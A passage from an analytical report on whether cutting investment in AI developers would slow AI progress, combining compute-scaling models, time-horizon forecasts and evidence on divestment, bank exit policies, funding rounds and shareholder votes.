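- **Few suppliers:** A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Money can come from millions of savers and customers, as well as from banks and governments.

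Limits on chips have weaknesses too. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. Companies can also evade controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggling as one way Chinese developers get American chips. Strict controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that countries could keep up the necessary global cooperation while training gets cheaper and the rewards of AI remain large.

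Supporters of cuts also reply that an individual saver can sell shares today but would have to persuade a government to restrict AI chips. Cutting investment may therefore be worthwhile even if it is less effective than restricting chips.

### What would settle the disagreements

| Question | Where the positions part | What would change a holder's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Do other investors replace those who leave? | Supporters of cuts expect a lasting gap. Opponents expect others to fill it. Supporters of conditions need companies to find replacement money costly. | Opponents: a campaign that raises a large developer's cost of capital for years. The other two: developers that raise as much as before, at the same price and on the same terms. |
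| Is money or chip supply the tighter limit on AI development? | Supporters of cuts think money matters most. Yudkowsky thinks a shortage of chips keeps every chip in use. | Supporters of cuts: chipmakers still sell everything they make after funding falls. Yudkowsky: AI chips go unsold. |
| Does spending catch up after a shortage? | Opponents of cuts fear a sudden rebound. Supporters expect a lasting delay. | Opponents: spending resumes only its old growth rate. Supporters: it returns to its earlier trend within a year or two. |
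| Can a cut spare the useful parts of AI? | Opponents think medicine and growth would suffer too. Supporters think existing models could provide much of the benefit. | Opponents: medical and business uses keep spreading while frontier training slows. Supporters: those uses shrink first. |
| Is a short delay worth having? | Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky thinks a partial slowdown only postpones the catastrophe. | Amodei: safety research makes little progress in the extra time. Yudkowsky: it produces a reliable way to control superintelligence. |
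| Do developers honour conditions that cost them money? | Supporters of conditions trust evaluators and contracts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to accept only weak terms. | Supporters: developers switch to lenders with no conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares: a leading developer halts a profitable model because an outside evaluator objects. |
| Can governments limit chips soon enough? | Supporters of chip limits think a law is the only adequate measure. Supporters of cuts want something people can use in the meantime. | Supporters of chip limits: developers reach the same capabilities with few chips or smuggled ones. Supporters of cuts: the leading AI powers agree to inspect each other's data centres. |

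## How much slower AI would advance with less money

Two quantitative models relate research compute to the speed of AI progress, so they can be used to estimate roughly how long a cut in compute would delay it. They don't cover how investors' decisions affect developers' supply of chips.

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The standard measurements appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives each agent more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the agent usually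 needs much less time.

### Computing and better algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that an agent's time horizon depends on two things multiplied together: the computing power that went into training (*C*) and how efficiently the algorithms use it (*A*). If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computing, *A* doubles. With *Y* for the time horizon and *F* for a function that the model does not specify in advance:

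*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take computing power too (*X*). Each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. The model combines these two effects:

growth rate of *A* is proportional to X^a / A^b

Here *a* is the elasticity of research speed with respect to computing for experiments. If *a* is 0.4, 1% more computing speeds up research by about 0.4%. The number *b* describes how fast ideas get harder to find.

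The link between computing and time horizons follows in four steps:

1. Algorithms improve at a steady rate only if X^a grows as fast as A^b. The growth rate of *A* must therefore be *a*/*b* times the growth rate of *X*.
2. The product *A* × *C*, which researchers call effective compute, grows at the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*.
3. From 2019 to 2025, computing and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can happen only if each 1% of extra effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, *h*.
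4. If developers divide their computing between training and experiments in constant proportions, *C* and *X* both grow at the same rate, *g*.

Putting these together gives:

growth rate of *Y* = *h* × (1 + *a*/*b*) × *g*

Every term on the right side of the equation except *g* is constant, so time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computing. In this model, money pays for both larger training runs and the experiments that make training more efficient.

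If computing grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, it would double once a year instead of twice, and a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every fourteen. If computing still grew threefold a year, the time horizon's doubling time would rise only to about nine months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *h* at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *a*/*b* at OpenAI. With fourfold growth in computing, these values imply a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR observed.

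### Evidence for the first model

To test step 3, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. If the theoretical model is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope, when both axes are logarithmic.

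The lines were nearly straight. After allowing each combination of model and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. Part of the mismatch probably arose because Llama's developers trained its small and large versions on the same amount of text, which left the large ones short of data. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. With *h* at 0.454, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

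The test has only 30 data points, and many of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. It also holds algorithms constant, so it does not measure whether more experiments produce better algorithms. The historical trend does not isolate the effect of experiments either, because developers were hiring researchers while they were buying chips. The same data imply that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

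Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour contributes to better algorithms. In that version, halving the growth of computing slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, if the number of researchers keeps growing as before. A company short of money might well hire fewer researchers too, which would bring the effect back towards 50%.

### Forecast delays

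The forecast uses OpenAI's plans for computing power, as reported in September 2025. They show it growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. That slowdown would delay the point at which AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. It would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years.

Harder tasks are delayed longer because AI can already do the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If extra computing gradually becomes less effective, as the slight flattening of the Llama and Qwen lines might suggest, the delays grow, from two years to seven for one-week tasks. These delays come from a slowdown that was part of OpenAI's plans even without investors withdrawing, and a funding cut would add to it.

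Time horizons have lately grown faster than the seven-month trend. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks, including twice as many that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, but it is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

With the shortest of these, halving the growth of computing would produce a doubling time of 178 days, which is still faster than the trend since 2019. The delay in calendar time also shrinks. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of about 167 hours requires 3.4 doublings:

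| Doubling time before the cut | Months from 16-hour to one-month tasks | Months if computing grows half as fast | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| 131 days | 15 | 29 | 15 |
| 89 days | 10 | 20 | 10 |

These figures depend on the trend continuing, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

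The acceleration doesn't fit well with the first model, which assumes a constant growth rate. Developers may have caused it by quickly moving more of their computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That boost would end once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing. Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up research, in which case halving the growth of computing might no longer halve the growth of time horizons.

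### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed limits on how developers use their chips, built a model to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The model accounts for automated research. In a 2026 estimate based on a modified version, a developer that lost 90% of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

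The baseline is a developer whose research compute stays constant. Most developers expect theirs to grow, so the slowdown relative to their plans would be larger.

Many forecasting models multiply all the computing a developer has ever used for training by the efficiency of its newest algorithms. This method works poorly for a sudden cut. Dividing the total by ten to reflect the cut would imply that the developer had lost most of its past training, although it still has the AI models it trained. Leaving the total unchanged would imply that every new algorithm improved years of old training without any of it being redone. The 2026 estimate therefore multiplies the computing used for training in each period by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at that time, then adds up the results.

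Let *Q* be this accumulated total and *C* the computing that goes into training each year. *A*, *X*, *a* and *b* mean the same as before. *Q* increases by *C* × *A* a year, so its growth rate is *C* × *A* / *Q*. Suppose the developer has to divide *C* and *X* by *k*, and its progress, measured by the growth rate of *Q*, becomes *N* times slower. *N* then follows from *k*, *a* and *b*:

1. With computing frozen, *Q* eventually grows at about the same rate as *A*. If *A* grew faster, *C* × *A* / *Q* would rise until *Q* caught up. Calling this shared growth rate *r* gives *r* = *C* × *A* / *Q*, or *A* = *r* × *Q* / *C*.
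2. Now compare the developer with one that kept all its computing, at the points where they reach the same *Q*. The developer with less computing has a *C* that is *k* times smaller and an *r* that is *N* times smaller. Its *A* is therefore *k*/*N* times as high, because it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability with fewer chips.
3. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to X^a / A^b. The cut makes X^a smaller by a factor of k^a. The better algorithms make A^b larger by a factor of (k/N)^b, since the easy improvements are already gone. So N = k^a × (k/N)^b.
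4. Moving every *N* to the left gives N^(1+b) = k^(a+b), and therefore:

N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))

If ideas never get harder to find, *b* is 0 and *N* is k^a, so the slowdown depends only on how much running fewer experiments slows research. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, *b* is very large and *N* approaches *k*. The developer then cannot make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and a tenfold cut slows progress about tenfold.

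For an example between these limits, take *a* = 0.4. The AI Futures Project drew on interviews and surveys for its assumption that ten times as much experimental computing raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which corresponds to that value. With *b* = 1.7, a value chosen here to match the median estimate, a tenfold cut gives:

N = 10^(2.1/2.7) ≈ 6

The same values show what smaller cuts would do:

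| Cut in research compute | Slowdown (*N*) | Time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 13 months |
| 25% | 1.25 | 15 months |
| 50% | 1.71 | 21 months |
| 90% | 6.0 | 6 years |

Just after a tenfold cut, progress would fall to a tenth of its earlier rate, because the developer would be adding a tenth as much training to the same accumulated total. It would then recover towards a sixth of the earlier rate. The slowdown also depends a little on timing, with a median of about fivefold if the cut came two years before AI could automate all coding.

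The model probably understates the slowdown by treating all training as a single continuous run. Developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the computing. The model may also overstate the slowdown, because it assumes that developers cut experiments, automated researchers and training equally. They could lose less progress by protecting whichever of these was most useful. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are currently improving.

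### A lower level or slower growth

"Less computing" can mean that a developer has fewer chips than before or that its chip supply grows more slowly. The two models suggest very different delays for these cases.

| What happens to research compute | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| It halves once, then grows fourfold a year again | A lasting delay of about 6 months |
| It falls tenfold once, then grows fourfold a year again | A lasting delay of about 20 months |
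| Its growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year and stays there | Half the speed: 6 months behind after one year, 2 years behind after four |
| It falls tenfold and stays there | Each further advance takes about six times as long as with frozen computing |

The first three rows are derived from the model by Whitfill and colleagues and apply once algorithms have adjusted. A single cut delays a developer by the time it needs to grow its computing power back. If computing power grows fourfold a year, halving it causes a delay of only six months. A lasting fall in the growth rate causes a smaller delay at first, but the delay keeps increasing.

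A moderate rise in the cost of capital that lasted ten years would therefore slow AI more than a six-month panic. But even if computing power stopped growing, progress would continue in both models, though it would slow each year unless AI took over more of the research.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers run short of computing power for experiments before they run short of researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Their model would no longer apply if one began.

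Anthropic may have moved some way in that direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to the main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration.

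If that is right, developers can make faster progress without buying chips any faster, and a funding cut would have less effect than the first model implies. But outsiders cannot check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

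Training compute is also only part of research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than 50%. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations limiting research compute.

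Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a developer lost half its research compute and kept the same labour, its software would improve 27% more slowly. It could make up the loss with 76% more labour, which AI might supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI was making research labour at Anthropic about 55% faster.

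However, AI agents that do research need chips too. If a company lost half its computing, its human researchers could keep working, but half of its AI agents would have to stop unless the company found a way to run them with less computing. If agents supplied all the labour in Greenblatt's formula, halving the computing would also halve the labour, and software progress would slow by 50% instead of 27%. Automation can therefore make a developer more dependent on computing, even while it speeds up research.

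Adding research labour also brings diminishing gains when computing does not increase with it. Redwood Research guesses that making research labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) similarly guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace.

These gains might even have an upper limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where labour can replace computing in AI research only as easily as it replaces machinery in US manufacturing. Software progress could then reach at most six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a developer had. The limit in such a model is proportional to computing, so a developer with half as many chips could reach only three times the present speed.

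Nobody knows whether AI research works like manufacturing. The answer depends partly on whether researchers can test important ideas on small models. Epoch AI notes that if the best new algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, a shortage of computing power would slow automated research much more.

How soon AI research is automated also affects whether a cut would come in time. METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. If the extrapolation is right, Anthropic books computing so far ahead that a cut in new investment today would mostly affect computing that arrives after AI has taken over the research.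 If automation takes five years or more, the cut would have time to take effect.

### Cheaper AI and chips already in use

Developers can reach the same capability with less money each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $290 million after one year and $80 million after two. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Cutting funding is therefore better at delaying new capabilities than at keeping existing ones from poorer developers.

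Both models already include better algorithms, so subtracting these savings from their delays would count them twice. The savings would also shrink after a cut, because researchers need computing to find more efficient methods. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. That growth could slow if chipmakers lost so many orders that they spent less on new designs.

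A stronger reason to expect a limited effect is that the chips developers already use would keep working even if investors refused to pay for new ones. Running them takes electricity, repairs and staff, but their owner has already paid the largest cost. Even if the owner went bankrupt, its creditors would usually earn more by renting out or selling the chips than by switching them off.

Losing new chips still matters when growth is fast. A developer whose computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, has acquired more than half of it in the past year. If it could buy no more chips, its research compute would stay roughly level until the existing ones wore out, which is much milder than the tenfold cut in the second model.

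A large developer would lose nine-tenths of its research compute only if it could not pay the rent on its computing or a government restricted what it does with its chips. The AI Futures Project proposes leaving at most 5% of computing for making models more capable. That could mean a cut of about nine-tenths at Anthropic, where training, research and internal use take at least 66% of spending on computing. Investors would find it much harder than a government would to force a cut that large by withdrawing their money.

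### The time it takes to build

New computing takes longer to arrive as developers grow. Epoch AI estimates how long different levels of investment take to produce results:

| A developer's investment in computing | Main thing it has to wait for | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 |
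| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new, advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

If an investor refuses to finance a purchase of chips, the developer may feel the effect within months. Chip factories take years to build, so cancelling one would have no effect for four or five years, but the effect would last longer because nobody could build a replacement quickly.

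Longer construction times also slow AI without any campaign to cut investment. Epoch AI estimates that a developer following the earlier trend would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but that longer construction times would delay this until around 2035. Investors add to the delay because they prefer to see whether one stage of growth earns money before they finance the next. A cut in investment would not slow AI further if it only removed money that developers could not yet have spent.

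Some projects move much faster than Epoch AI's table suggests. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. Developers can also give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing about fivefold a year for one or two more years, even if total compute grows more slowly.

Energy or data could run short before money does. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that such shortages will slow AI progress by 2030, but equally plausible that progress will continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They describe the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing will remain important. If computing turns out to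 matter less, cutting that investment would hardly slow AI.

### From share prices to research

A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, but it doesn't remove any chips the company already has. Suppose a company wants to raise $10 billion and its share price falls from $100 to $75. It now has to sell about 133 million shares instead of 100 million, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. If they accept this, the company can still build the same data centre. Computing capacity grows more slowly only if the company decides the data centre is no longer worth the cost or can't find enough buyers for the new shares.

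Losing all outside funding might have only a modest effect on a company like Alphabet, which could still add computing capacity at about four-fifths of its recent pace. If such a company planned to grow its computing from 100 units to 220 in a year but could afford only four-fifths of the new capacity, it would add 96 units instead of 120 and end the year with 196, 11% less than planned.

If this happened every year, the growth rate in the first model would fall by about 15%, and a year's progress would take about 14 months. The proportional effect would be somewhat smaller if chips improved, since the company's computing would also grow through better hardware. A developer with little income of its own would lose more. OpenAI would have to cut much further once its reserves ran out, and how much that slowed AI as a whole would depend on how its rivals responded.

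The effect on research also depends on which work the developer cuts. Suppose Anthropic lost a fifth of all its computing. Serving customers takes at most 27% of the company's spending on computing, so it could, in principle, cut only the computing that serves customers and leave research untouched, but it would then lose much of the revenue that pays for future chips. If it instead cut only training, research and internal use, these would shrink by up to 30%. With the values used above for the second model, a year's progress would then take about 16 months.

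## Whether investors and customers can withhold enough capital

Delaying AI by more than a few months would require withholding a great deal of money, and other investors and customers would have to not replace it. Economists have studied several attempts to withhold money from other industries, with very different results, and campaigners have begun to try it on AI companies.

### From a sale to a cancelled project

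Investors who divest hope to raise a company's cost of capital. Their sales lower the share price, so the company has to offer new investors a higher return, and it drops projects that would earn less than that return.

Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen, calculate how much divestment raises the cost of capital in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, which the Journal of Financial Economics published in 2025. They compare a market in which everyone is willing to hold every share with one in which some investors refuse to hold the targeted companies. The refusal raises the targeted companies' cost of capital, compared with that of other companies, by roughly:

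*P* × *V* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets, about 6% a year. The other three inputs depend on the campaign:

- *V* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value. The larger it is, the more shares the remaining investors have to absorb.
- *s* is the share of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the targeted companies. Dividing it by 1 − *s* compares the money that leaves with the money that stays.
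- *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of all the others. If it is 1, the two groups always rise and fall together. An investor can then replace one with the other without changing the risk, and needs no discount to do so.

In the baseline case, the targeted companies make up 27% of the market, 2% of investors refuse to hold them, and the correlation is 0.93. The formula then gives a rise of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital. A company with $100 billion of capital would have to earn an extra $4.4 million a year for its investors. If a data centre is expected to earn 9% and capital costs 8%, divestment on this scale would raise the cost to 8.0044%, and the company would still build it. Ordinary trading often moves the yield on a data-centre bond by more than that in a day.

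The effect is small mainly because the correlation is high. Other investors hardly mind owning a few more of the unwanted shares, so they will take them at almost the old price. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides on the paper, also try less cautious inputs. The ethical investment industry gives the highest estimates of the share of ethical investors, around 33%. With that figure, the effect rises to 10.6 basis points. To add one percentage point to the cost of capital, investors holding more than 80% of invested wealth would have to divest.

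They also looked for the effect in real share prices, using the FTSE4Good US index, a list of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. If ethical investors affect prices, a share should become more expensive when its company joins the index and cheaper when it leaves. Between 2002 and 2021, joining raised the price by only 0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a share loses 20% of its value when the cost of capital rises by one percentage point, a 0.24% price change corresponds to a change of about 1.2 basis points (0.012 percentage points) in the cost of capital.

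This test shows little about what a much larger campaign would do. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the biggest ethical index fund, which tracks a FTSE4Good index, managed $12 billion in a US stock market worth about $50 trillion. Little money moved when a company joined or left the index, so only a small change in price would be expected. The claim that even a large campaign would fail depends on the formula.

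Selling shares can also reduce the pressure on a company's managers because, as Van Binsbergen points out, the buyer probably cares less about the harm than the seller did. If the sale did lower the price, the buyers would earn higher returns than the people who sold on principle.

### The same formula for AI companies

AI companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500 by Scherer's count, a larger part of the market than the polluters and other companies in the baseline case. Their shares may also be more volatile and less correlated with the rest of the market. The full formula accounts for volatility with a further term, the variance of the targeted shares divided by the variance of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen leave it out because the two variances were about equal in their data. If AI shares are 1.5 times as volatile as the market, the term multiplies the result by 2.25.

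The table uses Scherer's 40% for the AI companies. The correlations and volatilities in those rows are assumptions, chosen to show how much the results depend on them.

| Targeted companies | Share of market | Correlation | Volatility compared with market | Basis points added if 2% of investors leave | If 10% leave | If 33% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline | 27% | 0.93 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 11 |
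| AI companies, closely tied to other shares | 40% | 0.93 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 16 |
| AI companies, less closely tied | 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 43 |
| AI companies, less closely tied and more volatile | 40% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 22 | 96 |

In the last row, divestment has about nine times as much effect as in the baseline, but the campaign would still need to be very large. If a tenth of investors divested, the cost of capital in the data-centre example would rise from 8% to 8.22%, which would stop a project expected to earn 8.1% but not one expected to earn 9%. To raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point, investors holding about 34% of all invested wealth would have to divest, compared with 82% in the baseline. The formula is an approximation and becomes less reliable when so many investors divest.

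Existing ethical funds may help some AI companies. Wharton's article lists Microsoft and Amazon as members of the FTSE4Good USA index, so funds that track this index of responsible companies hold their shares. To the small extent that such funds affect share prices, they make capital cheaper for two of the largest builders of data centres.

A higher cost of capital also matters less to a company that is returning money to its shareholders. Alphabet spent $45.7 billion buying back its shares in 2025 and paid $10 billion in dividends, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A fall in the share price would have let it buy back more shares for the same money. Alphabet became more exposed to the cost of capital in 2026, when it sought new money from investors.

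### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Berk and van Binsbergen's model describes shares, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy. Lenders are harder to replace than shareholders. A bank learns about a borrower over many years, and another bank without that knowledge may charge much more or refuse to lend. If enough banks withdraw, the borrower may not find a new lender at an acceptable price.

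The best evidence that this can happen comes from the coal industry. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) collected 126 statements in which 82 banks promised to limit their financing of coal. Many of the promises were narrow. The Japanese bank MUFG ruled out new coal power stations and mountaintop mining but little else, while Britain's Barclays planned to phase out most of its coal business. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the proportion of possible coal deals it banned, giving MUFG 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

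They then measured how exposed each coal company was, based on the banks it had used before the policies existed. A company that had raised half of its debt through a bank scoring 0.9 and half through a bank with no policy would have an exposure of 0.45. Companies with high exposure fared much worse than others of similar size in the same country:

- For each standard deviation of extra exposure, a company borrowed about 20% less a year.
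- After 2015, a coal power station whose owner had that much extra exposure was 41% more likely to close in any given year.
- The companies did not make up for the lost loans by turning to new banks or selling shares.

The draft estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, and the published version lowered this to 0.62 gigatons.

Green and Vallee found that when different banks lent to the same company in the same year, those with strict policies cut their lending more than the others did. A decline in the company's own business cannot explain that difference. Borrowers also noticed the change. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, described its banking relationships as strong in 2020, but by 2023 he found outside funding increasingly difficult to get.

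The banks that restricted lending to coal companies succeeded partly because there were so many of them. They had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt. Smaller efforts have failed. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customers. Only a few banks took part, and the borrowers replaced all of the lost credit.

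Withholding capital also depends on banks keeping their promises. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (2023) examines banks' policies against mountaintop-removal mining, in which companies blast away summits to reach the coal. On average, the policies made no meaningful difference to lending or mining, although larger banks and those under media scrutiny were more likely to reduce their loans. The paper suggests that banks announced the policies under pressure to improve their green credentials.

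Among AI companies, the neoclouds most resemble coal companies. CoreWeave depends so heavily on debt that it would have to build much less if most of its lenders refused to renew its loans and nobody replaced them. But its customers and suppliers could provide some of the money instead. Banks that wanted to repeat the coal result would have to persuade those customers and suppliers to withhold money too, or account for so much of CoreWeave's borrowing that nobody could replace them.

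A higher cost of capital can also make a company behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) measures how a company's environmental impact responds to its cost of capital. Heavy polluters polluted significantly more when financing became more expensive, while companies that were already clean changed almost nothing when it became cheaper. Investors who move their money from heavy polluters to clean companies may therefore increase pollution.

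This finding seems to contradict the closure of coal power stations. One possible explanation is that many of the banks refused to finance particular projects, such as new coal plants, so a company could not get the money by paying more interest. A general rise in the cost of capital, by contrast, lets the company choose what to cut. It may first cut cleaner equipment that would take many years to pay for itself, and keep running its old plant because that brings in cash now. An AI developer could similarly cut safety research and keep working on a product it can sell next month, although Hartzmark and Shue did not study AI companies. Lenders could reduce this danger by refusing only the projects they object to, if they can identify them.

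### Refusing to provide new money

Refusing to buy new shares, unlike selling existing ones, withholds money from the company directly. But Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves much, since plenty of others will want to fund it. They expect investors to achieve more by funding useful projects that would lose money, because those projects would not otherwise exist. By that reasoning, someone worried about AI would do more good by funding unprofitable safety research than by turning down shares in OpenAI.

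Whether others step in depends on how much the company needs and how attractive it looks. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), but cut the target to $15–20 billion as worries grew about spending on AI infrastructure. By 6 November it had received $11 billion. Some large investors showed limited enthusiasm, as The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* reports, and OpenAI planned to approach wealthy individuals for some of the rest.

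So investors can hold back billions of dollars from a leading developer within weeks. These investors seem to have done so because they feared for their returns, which investors care about without any ethical campaign. The immediate damage to OpenAI was still slight. The difference between $30 billion and $20 billion is less than the cash OpenAI expects to burn in three months of 2026, and the company still had large reserves. The lower valuation hardly mattered, because OpenAI would have to give up about 1.6% of the company to raise $20 billion, instead of 1.4%.

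Ethical investors would also struggle to organise a refusal, because a few very large backers supply most of the money. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Judging by the valuations, this $110 billion seems to have been the first part of the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March. If so, three companies provided about nine-tenths of the round, and two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, sell the computing power or chips that developers need. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that the backers in the autumn round included SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX, so state money can replace some of what private investors withhold.

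Withholding capital is therefore most promising against the neoclouds now, and against OpenAI once its reserves run low. It could hurt smaller developers without large corporate backers even more, but stopping them would do little to slow the development of the most capable models.

### Pension funds that already own AI companies

Many people pay for AI development through their pensions without knowing it. *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, a report from the Business and Human Rights Centre, identifies at least 182 pension funds that have put money into companies developing "high-risk" AI. Of these funds, 79 are public and 103 are private. Their members include teachers, nurses and firefighters. The 32 companies they have invested in include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

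"High-risk" here describes companies whose generative AI has current or possible future military uses, so the figure doesn't measure how many funds hold developers of dangerously capable AI in general. The briefing also doesn't report how much money the funds invested, and the figure counts a fund with a thousandth of its assets in these companies the same as one with a tenth.

The pension funds usually do not choose the companies. They commit money to a fund run by a venture capital firm, which selects the investments and typically contributes less than 5% of that fund's money. The pension funds then have little control over an investment once the firm has made it. They also cannot file shareholder proposals at many of the AI companies, because those companies are privately held.

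A pension fund has more influence before it commits to a venture capital firm's next fund than after. The briefing suggests writing conditions into the contract, such as human rights checks, regular reports on military uses and a list of forbidden investments. Investors in these funds already negotiate fees and exclusions, so such demands would not be unusual. But a popular firm could turn to investors who ask for less, and the briefing acknowledges that a pension fund acting alone may lose access. It says norms could shift if several pension funds ask for the same safeguards.

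### Shareholder votes in 2026

Investors who keep their shares can vote. Van Binsbergen argues that voting takes much less money than divestment when a vote is close, because if 49% of shareholders already support a proposal, investors can decide the result by buying a little over 1% more of the shares.

Shareholder proposals on AI lose by wide margins. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, they won an average of 7.6% of the vote in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The most successful 2026 proposal, which asked Amazon to report how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets, won 18.4%. Another, for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI, won 0.001%.

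The founders of Alphabet and Meta own less than a fifth of either company's economic value, but they hold special shares with ten votes each. These give them a majority of the votes, so no proposal they oppose can pass. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that all the special shares backed the board and subtracting their votes from the count.

| Proposal at Alphabet | Official support | Estimated support without the special shares |
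|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
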